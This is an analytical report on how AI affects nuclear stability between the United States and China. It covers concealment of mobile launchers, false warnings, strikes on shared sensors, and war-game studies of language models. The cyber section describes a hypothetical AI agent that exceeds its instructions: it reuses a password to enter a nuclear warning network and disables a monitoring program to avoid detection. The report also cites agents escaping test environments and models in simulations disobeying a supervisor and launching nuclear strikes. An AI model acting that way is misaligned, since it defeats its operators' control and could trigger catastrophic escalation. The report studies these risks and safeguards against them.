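The 1991 Gulf War also gives reason for doubt. American and allied pilots flew roughly 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, in open desert and with control of the air, but investigators could not confirm afterwards that they had destroyed a single one. Sensors have improved enormously since then, so the comparison is unfair to modern forces, but the Iraqis succeeded with simple methods such as using decoys and hiding launchers under bridges.

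China can also use AI to hide its launchers. AI could help it predict when satellites will pass, vary the movements of its trucks and transmit false radio signals. Edward Geist argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may be as useful for deceiving an enemy as for finding one. Cheap decoys can also force an attacker to use more warheads. If China had 100 real launchers and 300 decoys that American software could not distinguish from them, an attack with two warheads on each would take 800 warheads instead of 200.

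False data is a problem for both sides. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify wrong information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. An American program trained on pictures of Chinese launchers has mostly learned from what China allowed satellites to see. If China saved its best camouflage for a war, the program could perform well for years and then fail once the war began.

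An attacker's greatest difficulty would be finding and destroying almost every launcher. In the example above, with a 95 percent chance of finding each launcher and a 90 percent chance of destroying it once found, about 15 of 100 would survive on average. If each launcher's fate is independent, the chance that none survives is less than one in six million. Even with a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, the attacker would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. Missile defences might stop the missiles fired from the few surviving launchers, but a president who relied on this would risk losing several American cities.

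In reality the outcomes would not be independent. A software flaw could save dozens of launchers, while a stolen list of hiding places could lead to the loss of most of them. A perfect strike is therefore more likely than one in six million, but the chance of a disastrous one also rises, and a president could not know in advance which to expect. The Chinese nuclear specialist Wu Riqiang argued in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) that China had long relied more on this kind of doubt in an attacker than on being sure that many of its missiles would survive.

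Lieber and Press are probably right that nuclear forces have become harder to hide, and their critics are probably right that no sane American president would count on finding all of China's. But Chinese planners still have to prepare for a president who is desperate or badly advised, or who believes that China is about to fire first.

### When fear is enough

AI could therefore change China's forces even if it never found a launcher. Suppose American software can find half of China's 100 mobile launchers, but Chinese planners believe it can find 95 percent. They would expect only 15 to survive an attack, when 55 would. If they want 55 survivors, they will expand the force to about 380 launchers. Roughly 210 of those would survive a real attack, nearly four times as many as the planners wanted.

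American planners would then see a rival with almost four times as many launchers. They could not be sure that mistaken fear had caused the buildup, and they would have good reason to ask for more warheads, better sensors and a larger Golden Dome. Chinese planners would take these as confirmation of their fear. This is the security dilemma again, set off by an exaggerated estimate of the software.

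China could instead plan to launch on warning of an attack. If it believed that only 15 of its 100 missiles would survive, this would let it fire all 100 without building more. Launching on warning is cheaper and faster than digging silos, and a frightened government may find it more attractive. It is also more dangerous, because it adds the risk of a false warning to the risk that China has misjudged American software. Some of China's preparations, especially its satellites and loaded silos, would support this choice.

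If China overestimated how well American software can find its missiles, the United States would have trouble correcting that fear. American officials could say that the software cannot find most of the missiles, but they would say the same if it could. To prove it, they would have to show China which launchers the software had missed, and that would reveal which hiding places worked. China, likewise, cannot prove how many of its missiles would survive without revealing where they are. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the Times found that the fear could also make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal, which is already smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

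AI might also calm both governments by improving intelligence, which War on the Rocks notes could give commanders more time to make informed decisions. A Chinese leader who could see clearly that no American attack was under way would have less reason to fire early. But this would help only if China trusted its software, and PLA researchers have warned that such software may amplify false information.

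A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, like the one Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024, does little to ease this fear, because an American president could keep it and still personally order a strike on targets that a program had found.

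## How could a machine error or a cyber operation lead towards nuclear use?

A leader can keep personal control of nuclear weapons and still order their use because of bad information. A warning system could mistake something harmless for an attack. A conventional strike could destroy a radar that nuclear forces also depend on, or an AI program sent to spy on a network could go further than its operators intended. No publicly known nuclear alarm has come from modern AI, so the concern is based on Cold War history and inference about newer technology.

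### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. His computer indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, and it rated the warning highly reliable. Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack, and a Soviet pilot had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people.

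Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust such a new system. Ground radars, which can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, showed nothing in the minutes that followed. Investigators concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds and that the software had misclassified it as rocket exhaust.

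Petrov stopped a false report at the first step, using knowledge of American strategy that nobody had put into the computer. He probably gets too much credit when people say he prevented a nuclear war, as they often do, because he could not launch anything himself and several people above him would also have had to believe the warning.

In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into a live computer at the American air defence headquarters, and officers' screens showed a large Soviet attack. The officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and decided within minutes that there was no attack.

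### How much should an alert count for?

Arithmetic supports Petrov's doubts. Suppose that each time a warning system checks its data, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way. Suppose also that the system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the checks when there is no attack. About 91 percent of its alarms would then be false. These figures are invented, but most alarms will be false when real cases are rare, as with software that looks for a few warships among many merchant ships.

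A million checks would include 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 checks. The chance that any one alert means an attack is therefore:

99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) = about 9 percent

Suppose a second system has the same error rates. If the two systems make unrelated mistakes, the second will confirm about 98 of the 99 real attacks but only one of the 1,000 false alarms. When both systems raise an alert, they would be correct about 99 percent of the time.

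That result holds only if the mistakes are unrelated. If the same faulty AI model classifies data from two satellites, it will misclassify the same reflection in both sets. The second alert then adds almost no information, and the chance of an attack stays near 9 percent. Even if only one false alarm in ten had a cause that produced errors in both systems, the second system would confirm about 101 false alarms instead of one.

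| What the leader knows | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alert | 9% |
| Two alerts, unrelated mistakes | 99% |
| Two alerts, one false alarm in ten fools both systems | 49% |
| Two alerts from the same faulty model | about 9% |
| One alert, in a crisis when an attack already seemed a 1 in 100 chance | 91% |

The last row may matter most for the United States and China. The sensors in that row are no better than in the first, but leaders who already thought an attack was 100 times as likely would take the same alert as near proof. That would be reasonable if they had judged the danger correctly, but the Soviet leaders of 1983 overestimated it, since no American attack was coming.

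Warning centres check satellite data against radar data because the two systems are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Software that merges the data could weaken this protection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes plans by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Such a program could be very useful, but officers who saw only its combined result might mistake it for independent confirmation from satellites and radars. They would avoid this problem if they could still look at the radar data separately, as their predecessors did in 1979.

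### Trusting the machine

An official may also give an alert more weight than it deserves because a machine produced it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contradictory evidence or to stop looking for other evidence. Psychologists have measured it in experiments, and it may have contributed to deaths in war. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and shot the jet down, killing both men aboard. The Patriot used fixed rules rather than modern AI. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, so the crew's trust in the machine was only one of the causes.

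Agahi cites a more recent case, the American strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents it as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Whatever part the software played in Minab, planners choosing bombing targets normally have more time to check than a president would if missiles appeared to be on the way.

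For a false warning to end in a nuclear launch, people and machines would have to fail at several points.

| Step | What would have to go wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor picks up something harmless | The program classifies it as a missile | Software that recognises faulty sensors and harmless launches |
| Operators review the alert | They trust the program, or their second source shares its mistake | Raw data from a different kind of sensor |
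| Senior officers brief the leader | They report the attack as a fact and leave out the doubts | Officers who explain the chance of error, or a call to the other government |
| The leader decides | He thinks waiting will cost him his missiles | Submarines or hidden launchers that could retaliate later |
| Crews receive the order | The order is valid, so they obey it | Warheads in storage, away from the missiles |

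If each step independently let through one false alarm in ten, only one in 100,000 would get through all five. The real chance would be higher, though nobody knows by how much, because the steps are not independent: a convincing alert that leaves 15 minutes to respond puts pressure on the operators, the officers and the leader at once.

The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning of an attack, and the president can order this without anyone else's consent. He has good reason to wait, because US submarines could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed. China's leaders have less reason to wait because their submarine force is weaker. For now, their best protection against a false alarm is that most of their warheads are in storage.

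### Strikes on shared sensors and networks

The warning in the second case is partly true, because something has come under attack. *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by the nuclear policy analyst James Acton, describes how an attack meant to win a conventional battle could damage satellites, radars or communications that also serve nuclear forces. Acton called this overlap between nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement".

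American early-warning satellites are his main example. They detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so in a war over Taiwan they would help American forces defend Guam and aircraft carriers against China's conventional missiles. A Chinese commander would have a good military reason to blind them. If that happened, American officials would lose part of their ability to detect a nuclear attack and could not be sure why. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the Pentagon said the United States might consider nuclear retaliation for a non-nuclear attack on its warning or command systems.

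Acton identified two ways an attack on a country's sensors could lead towards nuclear use, besides the familiar pressure to fire weapons before losing them. In the first, the country takes the loss of its sensors as preparation for a nuclear strike. In the second, it does not yet expect a strike but fears that it will soon be unable to limit the damage from one. For example, missile defences need warning data to aim their interceptors, so American commanders might want to attack China's nuclear missiles while they still could, even if they had guessed correctly that China only wanted to protect its conventional missiles.

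American attacks on China could cause the same confusion. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam and attack ships, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American forces would hunt its launchers to protect their ships and would probably destroy some that carried nuclear warheads. Strikes on Chinese command posts could also be dangerous. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) draws on an American study which found that a nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run a conventional campaign. That separation reduces the risk, but according to the same study, staff at joint theatre command posts collect and analyse early-warning data. If the United States struck such a post to disrupt an invasion of Taiwan, Beijing could be left unable to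 tell whether nuclear missiles were coming.

An attack on a sensor may also be deliberate. Saalman describes a 2018 report in which academics at Tsinghua University suggested ways for a country to protect its retaliatory forces from AI-assisted reconnaissance, including attacking the enemy's detection devices. They recognised that the resulting security dilemma could cause accidental escalation. The academics are not PLA planners, but if the PLA adopted their idea, it would be attacking American sensors because it feared for its nuclear forces, and American officials would be right to see a nuclear purpose.

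AI could make these mistakes more likely by speeding up the choice of targets. Image-recognition software can identify a radar from its shape, but not which headquarters uses its data. Someone has to add that information to the target list, and someone has to look at it before approving the strike. An officer with one minute for each target may not check. The formal rules are also looser for a strike on a shared radar, which would normally count as conventional. Saalman notes that the American government promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" in conventional ones.

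Planners could reduce the danger by marking systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces on their target lists in peacetime and requiring a senior commander's approval to attack them. Governments could also build separate networks for the two forces, although that is expensive and would show an enemy which networks to attack first. More satellites would also help, because losing one would be less alarming.

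There is some evidence that leaders can tolerate attacks on their nuclear forces and warning systems. Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at several bases in June 2025, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to think a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. Chinese leaders could not rule out an American nuclear strike after a similar attack by the United States.

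Chinese strategists' views might also restrain escalation, at least on China's side. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found that these strategists doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, which would make Chinese leaders reluctant to start one. The strategists were also confident that a conventional war with the United States would not turn nuclear. That confidence is less reassuring, because a commander who is sure a war will stay conventional has little reason to avoid attacking an American missile-warning satellite.

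Entanglement also makes false warnings more dangerous. During a war, leaders would already think a nuclear attack much more likely than in peacetime. If they had also lost the radar they normally use to check satellite alerts, they would have to rely on the satellites alone. In the arithmetic above, a single alert under these conditions implies a 91 percent chance of attack.

### An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

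A cyber intrusion can create the same uncertainty without an explosion. Acton warned that a government might mistake spying on its warning system for the start of an attack, because a spy who can read data on a network can often disable the network too. An AI cyber agent might also do something that the government using it did not choose, because its operators give it a goal, such as copying files from a particular network, and it decides on the steps itself. In 2026, several AI agents left companies' test environments and reached the real computer systems of other organisations.

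For example, during a standoff over Taiwan, American operators could send an AI agent into a Chinese air defence network to copy maintenance records. The agent finds a password that also opens a neighbouring network, and uses it because nothing prevents it and more files seem useful for its task. That network carries nuclear warning data. The agent turns off a monitoring program to avoid detection, and some warning displays go blank. Chinese technicians find foreign software in one of their most sensitive networks and cannot tell from the code whether it is there for spying, to prepare for a nuclear strike or by mistake, and the Americans may not know either.

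Operators could prevent this most easily at the beginning. A written instruction to stay out of nuclear systems is weak protection if the agent cannot recognise one, or if an enemy has tampered with it. It would be safer to limit the agent's tools and passwords, make it stop when it loses contact, and require a person's approval before it enters a new network. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Her rule would cover an attack but not necessarily a spying mission that turned into one. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that governments discuss automated "firebreaks" inside command systems,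 which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

Defenders can keep nuclear networks physically separate from others, maintain a backup that doesn't depend on the same software, and avoid automatic retaliation. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai worries that one country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity by itself, and that the other country could take the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened.

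A phone call might stop the escalation, and Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents. But Chinese officers would still have to wait for their leaders to agree on a response, which "may take days if not longer", according to Carla Freeman, an American China specialist quoted by The Straits Times.

Even a prompt call would have limited value. An American officer could say that the agent had acted by mistake, but he would say the same thing if the United States were preparing to attack. To be more convincing, he could tell the Chinese where the software was and how to remove it, but that would give up secret access to Chinese networks in the middle of a crisis, which American intelligence agencies would strongly oppose. The two governments could decide in advance what they would disclose in such a case, but there is no sign that they have.

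A Chinese officer who had read about American plans to stop missiles before launch would find it hard to believe that foreign software in a nuclear network was there by accident. The Pentagon calls such operations "left of launch", and they could include cyberattacks. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues, from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, that AI is entering the systems that would predict a launch and help to prevent it. Some of this is inference and the tone is openly alarmed, so the article is better evidence of American interest than of an ability to disable Chinese missiles.

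A government could make the opposite mistake if nobody notices the intrusion. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems. It would then take risks it might have avoided had it known.

Most cyber intrusions come nowhere near causing a nuclear crisis. By 2023 American officials had found Chinese hackers inside communications and other infrastructure networks, including on Guam, and concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those networks in a war. The United States issued public warnings and removed the hackers' software, but did not respond with force. Intruders in a nuclear warning system would alarm American officials much more, but in peacetime they would normally have time to investigate. The danger is greatest if they discover the intrusion when the two militaries are already on alert.

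### AI in nuclear command today

The risk depends partly on how much AI the two countries have already put into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). American officials have said much more about human control over nuclear decisions than about the software itself. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Saalman quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, as saying in October 2024 that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also said a gap had to be bridged before the nuclear systems could adopt AI, which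 suggests that they had not yet done so on a large scale.

The Trump administration did not publish a new nuclear policy in 2025, so Saalman considers it unclear whether the 2022 wording still applies. Nobody has explicitly withdrawn it. In February 2026 a senior defence official told The Washington Post that the department's policy was still to keep a human in the loop, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*.

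In the defence act for 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or the checks that confirm an order is genuine, and that carrying out a president's nuclear decision should still require positive human action. The provision, summarised in the AI law database AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states a policy rather than a detailed ban. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a stricter bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

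Neither text would prevent a launch on a false warning, because the president would still be giving the order. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". The 2022 phrase about "informing" decisions could do more, since it covers the warning as well as the order, but the Pentagon has not explained publicly what a person has to check before passing a warning on.

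Nuclear AI is also a lower priority than these statements might suggest. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that it is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence, operations and office work, though they mention progress in using AI to protect NC3 networks from hackers. Saalman found many other American uses near the nuclear forces, such as bomber maintenance and research at the laboratories that look after the warheads. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, but none of these uses puts AI in the chain between a sensor and the president.

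Less is known about China. Chinese official documents describe principles of nuclear strategy but say little about how the command system works. In a November 2025 white paper, the government said it was improving strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but did not mention what software they use. Saalman had to rely on technical articles, contracts and press reports. In 2015 a state missile company began work on using deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, to combine data from several radars. An air force early-warning academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. In 2020 a PLA unit ordered an AI-based system to detect cyber threats.

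These projects show that Chinese engineers are developing software that a nuclear warning system could use, but not that China's system uses it. Saalman often writes only that AI "may" or "would" improve a particular Chinese weapon. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argues that China's move towards launching on warning gives the country more reason to use AI to process warning data. This is plausible because people would struggle to check all the data in the few minutes available. The group also describes a serious debate in China about the risks. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at a Chinese foreign ministry think tank, published an article on how AI in NC3 could make nuclear escalation more likely.

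There is no public evidence that either country would let a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand, which could pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, former American arms control officials, discuss Perimeter in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* and argue that the United States does not need an automated chain of command.

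Outsiders do not know which US and Chinese warning programs use machine learning, how often those programs are wrong, or whether officers see the raw data behind an alert. They also do not know how much AI enters the warning process through intelligence agencies.

### Could AI make false alarms rarer?

Computers and people caused false alarms long before machine learning, and better software might have helped in several cases. A program trained on how sunlight looks from orbit in different seasons might have identified the reflection that caused the 1983 false alarm. According to Agahi, the American arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of real ones, or detect a failing sensor.

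Some Chinese experts make the same case. The 2018 Tsinghua report argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers do not trust each other and have to guess at each other's intentions. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement. Rendall and colleagues, who are mostly worried about AI, accept that advanced systems might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions.

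AI could greatly reduce false alarms. If it cut the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, a million checks would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 1,000, and about half of all alerts would be real attacks. But officials would also come to trust the system more. If they believed one in 100 false alarms before the improvement and one in ten afterwards, they would believe ten false alarms in both cases, and the better software would not have made anyone safer.

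Such software is also hard to test for the situations in which it would matter most. Engineers can count false alarms in peacetime because they have years of data with no attack in them. They have no data from a nuclear attack, and little from a war in which both sides are jamming radars and firing hundreds of conventional missiles. A system with an excellent peacetime record could therefore fail in either situation.

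Faster processing could give leaders more time. If a submarine near China fired a missile, cutting the time needed to process the alert from four minutes to two would give Chinese leaders ten minutes to decide instead of eight. The extra two minutes could be enough to check a radar or make a call, unless the PLA used them to plan a faster response.

A leader would also have to trust the program when it classified an alarm as false. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, warns that people may doubt the decisions of AI in nuclear control systems during an emergency because they cannot see how it reached them. Petrov, by contrast, could tell his superiors why he thought the alarm was false.

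For the United States, the safest use of AI in warning is probably to look for reasons why an alarm might be false. If the software wrongly dismissed a real attack, the president would lose some land-based missiles but could still retaliate from submarines, whereas if it confirmed a false alarm, he could start a nuclear war. A Chinese leader who expected few of his missiles to survive would fear a missed attack much more, a concern that Saalman's 2018 article *Fear of False Negatives* discusses. Such a leader might set the same software to raise the alarm more readily, but would have less reason to do so if he were confident that enough of his missiles would survive an attack.

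## What do war games and experiments with AI show?

Warning software reports what its sensors have detected, but a language model can also suggest what to do next. Nobody has yet seen two nuclear powers handle a crisis with such a tool available, so researchers have turned to war games, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict, and to simpler experiments. In some of these, people command machines. In others, language models play national leaders, or people decide whether to take a machine's advice.

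### People in command of machines

In the war game behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players could set how much their autonomous systems did without human approval, and they used this setting to signal their resolve. A commander who lets his drones fire at anything that crosses a line gives up some of his ability to hold back, which makes his threat more believable but also makes it harder for him to change his mind. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

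A similar effect may occur with nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government could therefore have a reason to automate even if its machines were no better than its officers.

RAND's analysts also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. This fits the drone-loss experiments, in which officers responded more mildly when nobody had died. An enemy who expects a mild response has less to fear. But a single game can only reveal a possible danger, not show how common it would be. Yuna Huh Wong, the study's first author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that a good game "surfaces questions about what just happened", and it is reasonable to treat this game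 as a source of such questions.

### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game with no human players. In each game, one language model ran all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day it chose from 27 actions for each nation, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a second model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. They did not tell the models that it was a simulation.

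All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even from a peaceful start. The nations tended to arm against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. They also describe a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not make the models safer.

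Users may be able to reduce models' tendency to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a game with the same number of actions and days, played by a small model without safety training. Two changes that needed little expertise reduced the model's escalation. But the researchers did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

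None of these games included human players for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did. In that study, 107 national-security experts played through a fictional US-China crisis, and language models simulated the same decisions. The game had no nuclear options. The experts and the models agreed on a good deal, but the models were more aggressive in some choices. The models also gave much the same answers whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths". This is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting an opponent, because a staff officer needs to know how a cautious Chinese commander would act differently from a reckless one.

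### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play 21 games in pairs. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move and announced an intention. Each then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The action did not have to match the announcement.

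In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which in this game meant strikes on military targets.

| Share of its games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Escalated at least as far as threatening the enemy's cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

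The last row makes GPT-5.2 look more extreme than it was. Payne's rules included random accidents that pushed some nuclear actions one to three steps higher, and these accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one of them, the model had chosen strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an attack on cities. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

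No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied the most. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one test and be dangerous in another. That seems right, but he accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The most frightening scenarios also had deadlines. In one, the instructions read, "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Gemini launched its all-out attack on the fourth turn of that scenario. A human adviser who believed those instructions might have recommended the same thing.

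The scoring also favoured escalation. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game, so making a concession usually meant losing territory. Fighting weakened both sides' forces, but the published rules included no penalty for civilian deaths. Payne takes GPT-5.2's defeats as support for the theory that rivals exploit restraint, but under his rules a restrained player was bound to lose territory to a more aggressive opponent.

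Still, the rules did not force any player to use nuclear weapons. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns.

The models' forecasts may be more relevant to military staffs than the models' own choices, since staffs are more likely to ask a model what the enemy will do than to let it command. Payne scored actions on a scale where all-out conventional war was 100, the first nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Depending on the model, 51 to 66 percent of forecasts came within 50 points of what the opponent did, but 6 to 11 percent were at least 200 points too low. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose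 multiple nuclear strikes.

### Why another test found so little nuclear use

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that has developed military decision systems for the US government. They asked eight American and Chinese models to advise real countries in 76 invented crises. The models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers gave every model each prompt five times and shuffled the options each time. Including further questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, they collected about 380,000 answers.

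Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

Much of the gap between 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent comes from what each study counted. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two choices per turn. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in 31 choices would be:

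1 − 0.98³¹ = about 47 percent

So the length of the games could account for about half of Payne's figure. The rest probably comes from his scoring, his scenarios and an opponent that was also escalating. The single questions involved no retaliation and offered nothing to win.

A real crisis is closer to Payne's games in one respect, because leaders have to make many decisions, and a small risk in each adds up. But neither his 95 percent nor the 2 percent is an estimate of how often a crisis would turn nuclear.

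### What changes the answer

In *The Prompt War* (2025), Chupilkin tested which facts make a model more willing to go to war. He asked GPT-4o-mini to play a national leader and rate, from 0 to 100, its willingness to order an invasion. In each of five scenarios, he varied seven facts, such as public support and expected deaths, between a high and a low version, which gave 128 combinations per scenario. He ran each combination 100 times, for 64,000 answers in all, and repeated one scenario with four other models.

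| What the researchers changed | How far the answers moved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Nuclear threats or use in 8% to 23% of crisis answers | Jensen and colleagues |
| The country that the model advised | From about 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea | Jensen and colleagues |
| Extra sentences about national survival and a nuclear strike | From 1 percentage point lower to 8 higher, depending on the model | Jensen and colleagues |
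| Only the order of the options, over five runs | All five answers matched for just 43% of crisis prompts | Jensen and colleagues |
| An added option, "None of the above" | Models chose it in 19% of crisis answers | Jensen and colleagues |
| The model | Average willingness to invade from 2 to 39 out of 100 | Chupilkin |
| Public support for the war, from low to high | 26 points higher | Chupilkin |
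| Chance of victory, from low to high | 23 points higher | Chupilkin |

The choice of model makes a big difference. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, averaged 2 and 33 in the same scenario, so a headquarters that switched from one to the other would get very different advice about war in response to the same question. The developer's nationality is a poor guide to how escalatory a model is. GLM and DeepSeek, both Chinese, recommended nuclear threats most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, was the least escalatory of the eight models.

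On average, the models recommended nuclear options less often to the United States than to any other country, including China, even though China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call such differences bias, because some states really do threaten early nuclear use. The models also sometimes cited the no-first-use promise when advising China. But an American officer who used these models to anticipate China's actions could conclude that China was more likely than the United States to make a nuclear threat.

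When models chose "None of the above", they mostly combined the existing options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed across all topics had a nuclear element. The fixed list left out some of the more ordinary advice that a model might give if an official simply asked what to do.

Some of Chupilkin's conclusions go further than his data. He is concerned that civilian deaths lowered the model's willingness to invade by only 6 points. But he compared up to 5,000 deaths with at least 10,000, a much smaller contrast than a 30 versus a 70 percent chance of victory. He also describes the results as "remarkably consistent" across models, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 became less willing to invade when victory was likely.

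Two of his scenarios closely resemble a war over Taiwan. GPT-4o-mini averaged 30 out of 100 when it led a power about to seize a self-governing island, and 43 when it led an outside power that could defend the island. The 43 is hard to interpret because the question printed for all the scenarios asks whether to invade "Country B", which in the second case is the island the leader is supposed to defend. The higher score therefore may not show a preference for defending a partner.

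### Do people follow the machine?

A model's tendencies matter less if officials ignore its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how far 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China, relied on AI advice. Participants tried to identify aircraft, and could change their answers after seeing advice from either an AI system or a human analyst.

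People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the people who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The difficulty of the task, the participants' confidence in themselves and the description of the adviser's competence also affected how much they relied on AI.

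If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make some of them trust AI more than they should. The Pentagon is giving chatbots to three million people, many of whom will have that level of knowledge. But Horowitz and Kahn tested the public, not trained officers, and participants faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. They also could not assign participants different levels of experience with AI, so the more experienced ones may have differed in other ways.

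### What carries over to a real crisis

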